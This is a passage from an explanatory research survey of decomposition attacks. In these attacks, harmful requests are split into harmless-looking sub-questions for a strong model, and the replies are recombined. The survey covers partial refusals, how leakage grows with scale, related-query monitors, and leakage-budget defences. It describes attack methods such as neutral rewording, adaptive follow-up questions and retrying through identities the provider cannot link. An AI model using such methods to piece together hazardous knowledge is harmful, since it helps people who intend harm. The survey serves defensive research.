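Such a measurement would also show how much GPT-5's replies helped on the questions the weak model still got wrong, which accuracy can't show. GPT-5 answered nearly half of the sub-questions, yet the weak model got fewer than half of the main questions right. On the rest, the replies may have given it no useful information, or they may have moved it most of the way to the right answer. The second possibility would be worse for the provider, because a slightly better weak model would then answer those questions correctly.

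### Repeating the test on newer models

GPT-5, released in August 2025, is the newest strong model in these results. Running the same 50 questions on a model from 2026 would show whether it refuses them and whether splitting them still helps. But it would be a weaker test of uplift, because current open models may already answer many of them correctly.

A proper repeat would need new questions, filtered with newer weak models. Brown and colleagues showed that generating new questions with a different filter is possible, although they used a weaker filter model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, to produce 126 easier biology questions. In these tests, Llama-3.1-8B served as the strong model. It scored 40% by itself, and decomposition scored 84%. A version of Llama with its refusals removed scored even higher, which agrees with the WMDP result. That version's score gives a rough ceiling for what decomposition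 can extract.

Making the questions harder may be more difficult than making them easier. Only about 1% of candidates survived the original filters, and filtering with stronger weak models would remove more. The method also needs willing models that can answer questions the weak models can't, but as open models improve, the same models increasingly fill both roles. DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3, which supplied part of the answer key, are open models.

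Newer models have been tested as monitors for decomposition attacks. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) used nine models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, to compare monitors that read one message at a time with monitors that read everything so far. On decomposed tasks, reading everything so far raised AUC (the probability that a monitor ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a harmless one) by between 0.033 and 0.089 for all nine models. The harmful tasks came from the same data in which earlier researchers had found the effect, so this confirms the direction of the result on newer monitors but not on new material. The comparison also measures how well a provider can notice an attack, and a separate test is needed to measure how much a 2026 model would add to what an attacker already knows.

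## Do partial refusals and more capable models change what leaks?

The BSD results count each sub-question as either answered or refused, so they can't show whether a refusal still helped the attacker. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates hard refusals, which give nothing usable, from partial refusals, which decline but still help a little. It also compares models of different sizes from the same family.

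They started with 600 harmful requests, 50 in each of 12 areas ranging from cybersecurity to cheating in exams. The weak model was a version of Qwen2.5-14B with its refusals removed. It split each request into five neutrally worded sub-questions and later combined the strong model's replies into one answer. They varied only the strong model, testing three sizes of Qwen3 and three of Gemma 3, both open model families, along with DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-5.2.

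### Judging answers in pairs

The 600 requests have no answer key, so IIL can't be calculated for them. Instead, four language models judged pairs of combined answers to the same request. Without knowing which strong model had contributed to which answer, each judge chose the one that offered more practical help or declared a tie. A strong model won a request if at least three of the four judges preferred its answer. The win rates leave out requests on which no model got three votes.

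This measure can rank outputs differently from IIL. Suppose the employee in the launch example questions two assistants and writes a memo from each set of replies. The first memo confidently names Toronto, with a venue and a date. The second narrows the choice to Lisbon or Osaka. Judges who don't know the launch city might prefer the first memo because it is more specific, but its IIL is negative. The second memo raises the probability of Lisbon from 0.25 to 0.5, which gives it an IIL of 0.35 nats.

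A win rate also doesn't show how much either model leaked. If one model always raised the probability of Lisbon to 0.42 and the other to 0.40, perfect judges would give the first a win rate of 100%, even though the IIL scores would be 0.22 and 0.19.

Pairwise judging has the advantage of working on open-ended requests, and some evidence suggests that it tracks expert opinion. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026), experts compared 120 pairs of answers to chemistry tasks. A language model that compared answers agreed with the experts 88% of the time. A score based on counting expected technical terms agreed 75% of the time, and simply preferring the longer answer agreed 72% of the time.

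However, when the team inserted mistakes into good answers, the comparison method lowered the scores of only about half of those answers. It was also more structured than Liao and colleagues' method, because it broke each task into subgoals and compared every answer with reference answers. The 88% may therefore not apply to Liao and colleagues' judges, whose verdicts they didn't check against human experts.

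### How often did the models refuse?

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, sorted the replies to the sub-questions into hard refusals, partial refusals and replies with no refusal. Each strong model gave 3,000 replies. The table shows percentages.

| Strong model | No refusal | Partial refusal | Hard refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 98.57 | 1.23 | 0.20 |
| Qwen3 8B | 94.80 | 4.47 | 0.73 |
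| Qwen3 32B | 94.73 | 4.10 | 1.17 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 94.63 | 3.50 | 1.87 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.60 | 11.20 | 3.20 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85.93 | 8.70 | 5.37 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 83.97 | 4.97 | 11.07 |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.97 | 19.23 | 1.80 |
| All models | 89.65 | 7.17 | 3.18 |

GPT-5.2's hard refusal rate is about the same as that of Gemma 3 1B, a very small model. But when partial refusals are included, GPT-5.2 refused 21% of the sub-questions, more than any other model tested.

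Refusal rates also depend on how the sub-questions are written. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a test of decomposition attacks on AI agents, reports refusal rates of 1.84% to 6.19% on its own split tasks and 7.4% to 24.4% on those from another test. The paper suggests this is because its own sub-tasks look more harmless. GPT-5 answered fewer than half of the sub-questions in BSD, and GPT-5.2 had a low hard refusal rate, but the questions were different, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI's models have become more permissive.

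### Does a partial refusal still help the attacker?

In the pairwise comparisons, DeepSeek-Chat did worse than the two larger Qwen3 models and the two larger Gemma 3 models. Liao and colleagues attribute this to its hard refusals, which left the weak model with less to combine. GPT-5.2 remained competitive although it declined more often overall. They conclude that a model can recognise a risk, decline, and still reveal fragments that are useful when combined.

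The launch example shows how much the type of refusal can matter. Suppose the assistant answers the questions about dates and flights, but responds to the question about halls in one of three ways:

- It says only that it can't discuss venues. The other two replies leave Lisbon and Nairobi, so the probability of Lisbon ends at 0.5 and the IIL is 0.35 nats instead of 1.15. One hard refusal has prevented about 70% of the leak.
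- It says that it can't discuss events, but lists the three cities where the company has a large hall. This is a partial refusal, and the IIL is still 1.15.
- It says that it can't discuss venues, but adds that large halls need booking months ahead. This is also a partial refusal, because it gives some relevant information, but the employee learns nothing about the city. The IIL is 0.35.

A high rate of partial refusals is therefore compatible with a lot of leakage or very little. The evidence that GPT-5.2's partial refusals helped the attack is indirect, because the model answered about four in five sub-questions without refusing, and those answers alone might account for its results. A tester could check this by removing the partial refusals, combining the remaining replies again, and seeing how much worse the answer gets. On questions with an answer key, the tester could compare the IIL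 with and without the partial refusals.

The explanation for DeepSeek-Chat needs a similar check. The model gave 332 hard refusals, so at least 268 of the 600 requests had no hard refusal. If it also lost most comparisons on those requests, something else must have contributed, such as less detailed answers.

### Why partial refusals may become more common

OpenAI has trained models to give partial answers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the method OpenAI used for GPT-5. Older training taught a model to either comply or refuse, depending mostly on the user's apparent intent. The newer method scores each reply from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness, then multiplies the two scores to set the reward. An unsafe reply gets no reward, and a safe reply gets a higher reward if it offers general information or a useful alternative than if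 it only declines.

This is probably related to GPT-5.2's many partial refusals, although the paper covers only GPT-5. In a controlled comparison on prompts from ChatGPT users, Yuan and colleagues found that the new method made replies safer when a request could have a legitimate or a harmful purpose. But the score depends on one prompt and one reply, so a harmless reply can't lose points for what it adds to replies in other conversations.

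Some partial answers are also risky by themselves. *OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) contains 115 sets of prompts, each with benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. When models responded to the ambiguous version with a high-level answer on the original topic, a judge model often rated the answer unsafe. Answers that first changed the request into a safer task were rated unsafe much less often.

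It is unclear whether redirecting requests, instead of answering them vaguely, would help against decomposition attacks. Liao and colleagues describe a partial refusal in which GPT-5.2 redirected the request to a legitimate purpose. They argue that the details it gave could still help an attacker, but they didn't measure how much. Uppaal and colleagues judged one reply at a time, so we can't tell from their results either.

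### Other measurements of partial answers

Partial answers are common in biology too. Weidener and colleagues found that nine of 18 frontier models often hedged but still helped with the study's most sensitive protein-design prompts. A simple refusal rate does not measure this partial help. The study leaves open whether the help would be useful to someone planning harm.

The effect is easier to measure when a model has to protect a specific piece of information. In *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), models had a protected value in their input while users tried to extract it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials, and 27 of those answers were refusals that quoted it. Such a refusal might read, "I can't confirm that the launch is in Lisbon." A tester who counted refusals as successes would have missed these 27 leaks.

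*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests whether agents reveal private facts by joining information from separate sessions. It scores disclosure, refusal, helpfulness and task completion separately because a partial refusal can still contain useful content. The disclosure scale has five points, ranging from general advice to an answer that links a person to a particular procedure, place and date.

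A model that correctly refuses to reveal a secret may still leak it through its other replies. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, an adversary trained to extract secrets recovered full Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. But all three studies concern secrets in a model's input or stored records, so their leakage rates don't measure how much hazardous knowledge leaks from a model's training.

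### Do larger models give more useful answers?

In both the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, the judges preferred the combined answer more often when a larger model had supplied the replies, even though larger models also gave more hard refusals. The better answers evidently outweighed the extra refusals.

The table shows how often at least three judges chose the same winner, and how often all four did.

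| Models compared | Majority verdict | Unanimous verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 8B | 87.3% | 54.8% |
| Qwen3 0.6B and 32B | 95.5% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3 8B and 32B | 79.5% | 47.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B and 12B | 80.5% | 49.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B and 27B | 84.2% | 56.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 72.7% | 38.7% |

Majority verdicts can easily arise by chance. If four judges chose between two answers by tossing a coin, at least three would agree 62.5% of the time, and all four would agree 12.5% of the time. Unanimous verdicts are therefore stronger evidence that the judges were not choosing at random. The evidence is weakest for the step from Gemma 3 12B to 27B.

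The win rates appear only in a chart, but the published agreement statistics can be used to estimate roughly how the votes were split. Fleiss' kappa measures how much more often judges agree than they would by chance, given each model's overall share of the votes. In the comparison between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models, two judges picked at random agreed about 87% of the time, but kappa was only 0.146. Chance agreement must therefore have been about 85%, which means one model received about 92% of the votes. By the same calculation, Qwen3 8B received about three quarters of the votes against the 0.6B model, and Gemma 3 12B received about two thirds against the 1B model. These are estimates because the exact number of ties isn't known.

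The judges disagreed most about Qwen3 32B and GPT-5.2. They reached a majority verdict on 485 of the 600 requests, but 362 of those were three to one and only 123 unanimous. Perhaps one judge usually favoured a different model from the other three, in which case the result would depend heavily on who was on the panel. Liao and colleagues treat the low agreement (a kappa of 0.066) as a sign of uncertainty and don't claim a definitive ranking.

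### Absolute scores and the missing control

Liao and colleagues also had four judge models score each combined answer separately. A refusal scored 0, and other answers scored up to 1 depending on how convincing and specific they were. The averages also rose with size:

| Strong model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3 0.6B / 8B / 32B | 0.845 / 0.940 / 0.961 |
| Gemma 3 1B / 12B / 27B | 0.915 / 0.950 / 0.955 |
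| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.946 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.980 |

These scores are so close to the maximum that they barely separate the better models. Depending on the judge, between 69% and 90% of answers got a perfect score. DeepSeek-Chat scored slightly higher than Qwen3 8B here but did worse in the pairwise comparison, so their order depends on the method.

The most surprising figure is the 0.845 for Qwen3 0.6B, a model small enough to run on a phone. The judges may have rewarded convincing but wrong answers, or much of the content may have come from the weak model that combined the replies. Liao and colleagues instructed that model to use only the replies, but models don't always follow such instructions. Glukhov and colleagues saw a weak model add its own information in a similar role.

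The weak model had 14 billion parameters, which made it larger than four of the eight "strong" models. An attacker who could run it would have little reason to consult a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The paper doesn't include the important control, in which the weak model answers its own sub-questions. The results suggest that Qwen3 32B gives more useful replies than Qwen3 0.6B, but not that either adds anything to what the attacker already has.

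The paper also doesn't compare the attack with asking the original questions directly, so we can't tell how many of the 600 requests the strong models would have refused, or whether splitting them helped.

Two other studies found that more capable models leak more, although in different settings. Kaunismaa and colleagues measured how much an open model improves when an attacker trains it on harmless-looking replies from a safeguarded model. The open model improved more when the safeguarded model was more capable. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote open-ended text while holding a secret, and a guesser then chose between two options. Text from models with 3 or 8 billion parameters revealed nothing about the secret. For models from two families with at least 12 billion parameters, the leakage measure rose to 83–84%, where chance is 50%.

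Telling the models to avoid anything related to the secret made most of them overcorrect. The guesser then did worse than chance, but reversing its guesses recovered most of the signal. A hard refusal could leak information in a similar way. If the assistant answers questions about halls in Toronto, Osaka and Nairobi but refuses to discuss halls in Lisbon, the refusal suggests that the launch will be in Lisbon.

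### A theorem about scale

Liao and colleagues also prove a result about why better models might leak more. They compare the deployed model with an ideal model that has learned its training data perfectly, so it gives each possible answer exactly as often as the data imply.

Suppose an attacker asks k sub-questions and combines the answers. Let R be the probability that the result is forbidden when the deployed model answers, and R* the probability when the ideal model does. The excess loss, Δ, measures how far the deployed model's answers are from the ideal model's, on average, in nats per answer. If every sub-question has the same average excess loss, then

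|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ/2).

The proof has three main steps:

1. The sub-questions go to separate conversations, so the answers are independent and their differences from the ideal add up to kΔ.
2. Combining the answers can't increase this difference. This is a form of the data processing inequality, which Glukhov and colleagues also use.
3. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality converts the difference into probabilities. If two distributions differ by D nats, the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most √(D/2). Here, the event is a forbidden result.

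With five sub-questions and an excess loss of 0.02, the bound is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the ideal model would produce a forbidden result 30% of the time, the deployed model would do so between 8% and 52% of the time. Cutting the excess loss to 0.005 would halve the bound to 0.11.

Once kΔ reaches 2, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. With five sub-questions, this happens at an excess loss of 0.4 per answer. Staying below 0.4 is a strict requirement because the loss is summed over all the tokens in an answer. An excess loss of just 0.01 per token adds up to 0.5 over 50 tokens. Liao and colleagues don't estimate the excess loss of the eight models they tested, so it's unclear whether the bound is informative for any of them.

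The theorem also doesn't prove that risk must rise with scale. If larger models have a lower excess loss, R must lie within a narrower range around R*, but it could approach R* from above or below. If the training data contain nothing that could be combined into a forbidden answer, R* is 0 and the narrower range keeps R closer to 0. Even where R* is high, the gap between R and R* can grow for a while as long as it stays within the bound.

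Safety training teaches a model to withhold answers that its training data would support, which moves it away from the ideal model and may increase the excess loss. The theorem is therefore more informative about models before safety training than about GPT-5.2. It also doesn't give providers a leakage cap they could enforce.

### Recovering withheld instructions

To test the idea behind the theorem, Liao and colleagues trained small models from scratch. They took 100 everyday instructions from WikiHow, a site of how-to guides, and had a language model break each one into separate facts. They added the facts to the training text but left out the instructions. In an invented example, the training text might include the facts that vinegar dissolves limescale and that a kettle needs rinsing after cleaning, but no instructions for descaling a kettle.

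The models all had three layers and differed only in width, from 32 to 512. Wider models gave the withheld instructions a higher probability. Since the full instructions never appeared in training, the models can't simply have memorised them.

But a wider model is better at predicting almost any text, so the team needed a control. The paper describes this control in two different ways. According to the main text, it was a second set of 100 instructions whose facts were also in the training text. If so, it doesn't isolate the effect of the facts, because the model was trained on the facts for both sets. A difference between the sets might mean only that one was easier. According to an appendix, the team trained one model on the facts for the first set and another on the facts for the second, then tested both on the first set of instructions. This would be a much better control, because only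 one of the models had seen the relevant facts.

The advantage over the control grew with width. If the appendix is right, wider models benefited more from the scattered facts, but they may not have learned to combine them. A model that has often seen "vinegar", "limescale" and "kettle" in the same training text will assign a higher probability to a sentence with all three, even if it can't work out the steps.

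The link to actual risk is also weak. Liao and colleagues prove that if a model has a loss of L on a forbidden text, the probability of a forbidden result is at least e^(−L). Here L is the total loss over the whole text, while the experiment reports the average per token. At 2 nats per token, an instruction of 100 tokens has a loss of 200, so the guaranteed probability is e^(−200), practically zero. The experiment supports the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that a model would ever write out the instruction.

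### Finding the other sub-questions

If individual replies are hard to judge, a provider could instead look for questions that serve the same hidden purpose. Liao and colleagues trained a small model to search a bank of past questions for ones that share a new question's purpose, even if their topics differ. A guard classifier then reads the new question along with the closest matches.

The test used 2,005 reworded sub-questions from harmful and benign tasks. With five matches for each question and Llama-3.1-8B as the classifier, the system caught 843 of the 1,102 harmful sub-questions (76%) and wrongly flagged 81 of the 903 benign ones (9%).

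The right matches were harder to find in a bank that also held 50,000 questions and messages from real users, along with deliberately similar questions from other tasks. The top match for a harmful sub-question came from the same task 51% to 62% of the time, depending on the search model, compared with 88% to 96% for a benign sub-question.

False alarms would also be a bigger problem in practice than in the test, where more than half of the questions came from harmful tasks. If the true share were one in a thousand and the error rates stayed the same, fewer than 1% of flagged questions would come from harmful tasks.

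## Can a provider cap leakage, and what would it cost ordinary users?

Searching for related questions helps only when the search finds them. Glukhov and colleagues instead propose a defence called information censorship, which limits how much an attacker can learn on average, even if nobody notices the attack. They prove that any such limit also restricts what honest users can learn.

### From one conversation to a guarantee

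IIL measures leakage in a conversation that has already happened. A provider that wants to promise a cap on leakage in advance has to consider every reply the model might give. *Expected IIL* is the average IIL over all those replies, weighted by how likely the safeguarded model is to give each one.

Suppose a reply would raise the probability the employee assigns to Lisbon from 0.25 to 0.9, which leaks 1.15 nats. If the assistant gives that reply half the time and otherwise returns nothing, the expected IIL is 0.58 nats.

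The guarantee has two parameters, k and ε. A defence satisfies it if the expected IIL is at most ε for every set of k queries and every attacker the provider wants to cover, where an attacker is defined by a set of starting beliefs. The limit holds even for the worst covered attacker and the worst queries, but it applies to leakage averaged over the possible replies. With ε at 0.1 nats, a defence could still leak 2 nats one time in twenty.

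### Does leakage add up over several queries?

Checking every possible set of k queries would be hopeless. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a composition theorem, which starts from a limit on single queries. If no single query leaks more than ε on average, then for k queries

total expected IIL ≤ kε + D₂ + D₃ + … + Dₖ.

Each D measures how much one reply depends on the earlier replies once we know the correct answer. The defence must treat every query alike because an attacker can start a new conversation for each one.

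The D terms vanish, and leakage adds up across replies, if the correct answer completely determines the replies or if the replies are independent of each other given that answer. Glukhov and colleagues suggest that this could happen when the model has a single true answer and all its replies follow from it.

The launch example shows why the terms may not vanish. Suppose the employee knows that each of the three lists will leave out a different city that isn't hosting the launch. For now, we count information about all four cities, not just the correct one. One list cuts four equally likely cities to three, which gives ln(4/3), or 0.29 nats. Three times that is 0.86 nats, but the three lists together identify the city, which gives 1.39 nats.

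The difference arises because no two lists leave out the same city. If each list left out a wrong city at random, two of them would often leave out the same one, and the average total would be 0.80, which is within the sum. Here, the D terms come to 1.50 and the theorem allows a total of 2.37 nats. That is more than the employee had left to learn, so the bound is correct but doesn't usefully limit the total.

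Real attacks could easily produce this kind of dependence, because an attacker chooses later questions to fill the gaps left by earlier ones. The theorem doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that the attacker fixes all k queries in advance. In the attack described in the same paper, the attacker writes the second round of sub-questions after reading the first round of replies.

### A gap in the proof

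A more basic problem is that the theorem can fail for expected IIL. The last step of the published proof sums over all possible answers, but expected IIL counts only the impermissible ones. The proof does work for mutual information.

For example, suppose the employee assigns a probability of 0.45 to Toronto, 0.45 to Osaka and 0.1 to Lisbon, and Lisbon is the only impermissible answer. One reply reveals whether the launch is in Asia, and another reveals whether it is in North America. The launch city determines both replies, so the D term is 0.

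- The first reply is "no" 55% of the time, which raises Lisbon from 0.1 to 0.18. The expected IIL is 0.06 nats, and it is the same for the second reply, so the theorem would cap the pair at 0.12.
- Both replies are "no" 10% of the time, which raises Lisbon to 1 and leaks 2.30 nats. The expected IIL of the pair is therefore 0.23, nearly twice the cap.

This calculation assumes that the guarantee covers only attackers with these starting beliefs. Covering more attackers would raise ε, which could hide the problem. A provider could instead cap mutual information, for which the proof does hold, but this would lose IIL's focus on impermissible answers.

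The example also shows that a cap on the average leak may still allow a much larger leak for a particular secret. The 0.23 is an average over launches in all three cities, weighted by the employee's starting beliefs. If the launch really is in Lisbon, both replies are always "no" and the leak is always 2.30 nats, ten times the average. The proofs need this weighting because they assume that the attacker's possible later beliefs average out to the starting belief, which isn't true when the secret is fixed and the assistant is truthful.

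### Answering at random

The October 2024 preprint includes a defence meant to meet the guarantee. It adapts *randomised response*, a survey technique that protects people by adding chance to their answers. With probability t, the defence passes on the model's reply. Otherwise it returns something harmless, such as an empty message. The provider sets

t = ε / (expected IIL of the worst single query),

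or t = 1 if the worst query already leaks less than ε.

If the worst query leaks 2 nats and ε is 0.1, then t is 0.1/2 = 0.05, so the model answers one query in twenty. To keep the total at 0.1 over six queries, the provider has to limit each query to 0.1/6, or about 0.017 nats. That makes t about 0.008, or one answer in 120. This assumes that the D terms are zero and that leakage adds up across queries. If leakage doesn't add up, t has to be even lower.

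If an empty message is worth nothing to ordinary users, the model's expected usefulness to them falls to t times what it was. If the model answers an average of one query in 120, an honest user with six questions would get no answers about 95% of the time. They could keep asking, but so could an attacker, and every attempt counts as a query under the guarantee.

Assuming six queries also favors the provider. If an attacker can send 600 queries through several accounts, the same calculation gives one answer in 12,000.

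The defence makes leaks less frequent but doesn't reduce how much each one reveals, because the attacker receives the whole reply whenever the model answers. An attacker who needs one particular answer will usually fail, but one who would accept any of several thousand dangerous facts will eventually get some.

A provider that withheld replies only on sensitive topics, to spare other users, would often apply the defence to the wrong queries, because the sub-questions in a decomposition attack don't look sensitive. The proof also assumes that an empty message doesn't change the attacker's beliefs, which is reasonable if every query has the same chance of getting one. If empty messages are more common for questions about Lisbon, they give the attacker a clue. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) raises a similar concern about refusals, whose wording might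 tell an attacker whether the model has the information.

Glukhov and colleagues moved this defence to an appendix in the published version. The main text keeps the guarantee and a more general result about honest users.

### What could honest users still learn?

Randomised response is a crude defence, and a better one might harm honest users less. The general result limits how much better any defence that caps single-query leakage at ε could do. It measures usefulness as the mutual information between the replies and the answer to the honest user's own question. For any query, this is at most

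ε + H + P.

H is how uncertain the honest user's answer would remain if we knew the answer to the attacker's question. P is how much the attacker learns from the replies about permissible answers, which include wrong ones. The bound uses the malicious question and attacker that make H + P smallest, so one malicious question that overlaps with the honest one is enough to make the bound strict.

Suppose a colleague in logistics needs to know which of the four cities should receive the stage equipment. Knowing the launch city answers that question, so H is 0. If P is also 0 and ε is 0.1, the colleague can learn at most 0.1 of the 1.39 nats they need, or about 7%. A second colleague wants to know which of four caterers the company prefers, and knowing the launch city doesn't help answer that. H is 1.39 for this malicious question, so the bound doesn't restrict what this colleague can learn.

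A provider can't both hide a fact and give it to people who need it for good reasons. A microbiologist and an attacker may need the same answer, and a defence that checks only the replies can't give it to one without giving it to the other.

A defence could give more information if its replies made attackers more confident in permissible answers. Glukhov and colleagues think this may be difficult, depending on what attackers initially believe. It could also harm honest users if those answers were false.

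However, the result is only an upper limit, so it doesn't guarantee the second colleague anything. Randomised response would leave them with one answer in twenty, even though their question has nothing to do with the secret.

### Can anyone calculate the worst case?

To set t, a provider needs to know the most that any query could leak to any attacker. This is a maximum over every text that anyone could type and every set of starting beliefs that the provider wants to cover. Nobody can compute it for a deployed model.

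Testing doesn't solve the problem, because testers can measure only the queries they think of. If the worst query they find leaks 1 nat but another leaks 2, the provider will set t at 0.1 instead of 0.05 and leak twice as much as it promised.

Another problem is that IIL has no upper limit for an attacker who starts out almost certain of a wrong answer. If the provider covers all such attackers, and some query would correct their mistake, the worst case is infinite and t has to be 0. To keep t above 0, the provider has to leave some attackers out, even though it can't observe what real attackers believe.

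Limiting the number of queries would be easier. *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents* (2026) notes that information measures are hard to estimate in real systems, but that budgets and rate limits cap the total length of an interaction, and so the total leakage. The cap works only if the provider can tell which queries belong to the same attacker.

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that if attackers can keep retrying through identities that the provider can't link, no policy that rarely blocks honest users will keep stopping them. None of the ten policies they tested stopped the attacks while blocking at most 1% of requests from honest users who wanted the same information as the attackers and at most 0.5% of unrelated requests.

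Their experiments measured whether an attacker collected all the pieces of a task, not how many nats leaked. But the result agrees with the calculation for randomised response, which protects by refusing nearly everyone. Reliable identity checks could improve the trade-off, although Sun and colleagues note that these checks reduce access and privacy.

### A leakage budget that works for private documents

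Glukhov and colleagues didn't test randomised response on a language model, and no later test seems to have appeared by October 2026. The closest working system, ADLER (Yuan, Du and colleagues, *Answer-Only Disclosure*, 2026), instead protects private documents that users want help with but don't want to send to a cloud provider.

A small model on the user's device reads the document, while a large cloud model receives only a version that the user has approved, such as the question alone. For each token of the answer, the cloud model supplies probabilities, and the device shifts them towards what the document supports before it picks a token. The device adds up the sizes of these shifts, in nats, and stops using the document once the total reaches a set limit. Besides the approved version, the cloud provider receives only the answer as it is generated.

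The team tested this on school maths problems, with every number hidden from the cloud model. With an unlimited budget, ADLER raised the accuracy of the smaller of two on-device models from 0.41 to 0.83, compared with 0.92 when the cloud model received the full problem. But each answer used an average of 52 to 72 nats of the leakage budget. A budget of 64 nats kept about two thirds of the accuracy gain, and a budget of 16 or less kept almost none.

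A random six-digit code contains 13.8 nats of information. A budget of 4 nats guarantees only that the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code is no more than 34%. Budgets also add up, so three answers about the same document at 4 nats each could reveal up to 12 nats.

The leakage ADLER records is easy to calculate, unlike the worst case for a deployed model, because the device can compare each token's probabilities with those of a process that has never used the document. To do the same for hazardous knowledge, a provider would need a second model that lacked this knowledge but was otherwise identical. Unlearning might produce something close, but both models would still know the same background facts, so the ledger would record no leakage for replies that gave only those facts, such as the ones about halls, dates and flights in the launch example.

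### Counting queries instead

A provider that can't cap leakage might still want to know how many queries an attack needs. Kaneko and Baldwin, in *Bits Leaked per Query*, which they presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, offer a formula for this. They define leakage as the mutual information between what the attacker sees after one query and a target property, such as the text of a hidden instruction or whether a jailbreak succeeds. They then claim that an attacker needs at least

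log₂(1/error) / (bits leaked per query)

queries, where "error" is the probability of failure that the attacker will accept.

For an error of 1%, the numerator is log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. The attacker therefore needs at least 67 queries if each leaks 0.1 bits, or at least 34 if each leaks 0.2 bits.

The formula can't be a strict minimum in general. If the secret is a yes-or-no fact and one reply reveals it completely, that reply leaks 1 bit and reduces the error to 0, yet the formula gives a minimum of seven queries for an error of even 1%. The proof mistakenly uses an upper limit on a quantity in place of a lower one. The formula makes more sense when each reply is a weak, independent hint and the attacker has to collect many of them.

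*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* avoids this problem with a simpler bound. It divides the information in the whole secret by the leakage per query to get the minimum number of queries. Identifying the launch city among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so at 0.1 bits per query an attacker needs at least 20 queries to be certain.

In experiments, Kaneko and Baldwin attacked seven models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a small version of GPT-4o. When the attacks adapted to earlier replies, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of queries needed. Attackers who saw only the answers needed about a thousand queries. Adding the model's token probabilities cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

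These experiments covered jailbreaks, the extraction of hidden instructions, and the recovery of text that a model had been trained to forget, but none used decomposition. For jailbreaks, the target property is whether a safety classifier flags the reply as harmful, so the measure uses information theory to describe a security adversary and doesn't measure what the attacker learned about a forbidden question.

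The leakage figures are also estimates, made with a trained neural network and methods designed to give a lower bound on mutual information. If the true leakage is higher, the minimum number of queries is lower than the formula gives, and a provider that set its rate limits by the formula would allow too many queries.

### How this compares with differential privacy

Glukhov and colleagues model their guarantee on differential privacy, which also has a budget that queries use up. A system is differentially private with parameter ε if adding or removing one person's record changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, or about 10% when ε is 0.1. If a system answers six queries at 0.1 each, the total ε is at most 0.6.

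The two kinds of budget add up for different reasons. Differential privacy's guarantee covers every possible output, whatever the attacker already knows, including all earlier outputs, so it needs no terms for dependence between replies and still holds when the attacker adapts. The guarantee for IIL limits only an average, for particular starting beliefs, which is why the D terms appear. Kaneko and Baldwin also add up leakage over queries, but they use the total to estimate how much effort an attack takes, not to limit leakage.

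Differential privacy also solves an easier problem than limiting the leakage of hazardous knowledge. An average salary over 10,000 people barely changes if one person leaves, so a small amount of noise can hide that person and keep the average useful. But many documents may contain the same hazardous knowledge, and removing any one of them would change the model's answers very little, so a differentially private model could still contain all of it.

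Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from drawing conclusions from general facts. *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026) gives the example of job titles that strongly predict salaries. Someone who knows a colleague's title can estimate their pay even if the system protects the payroll perfectly. Differential privacy limits only what the system reveals beyond that. Decomposition attacks rely on the same kind of inference.
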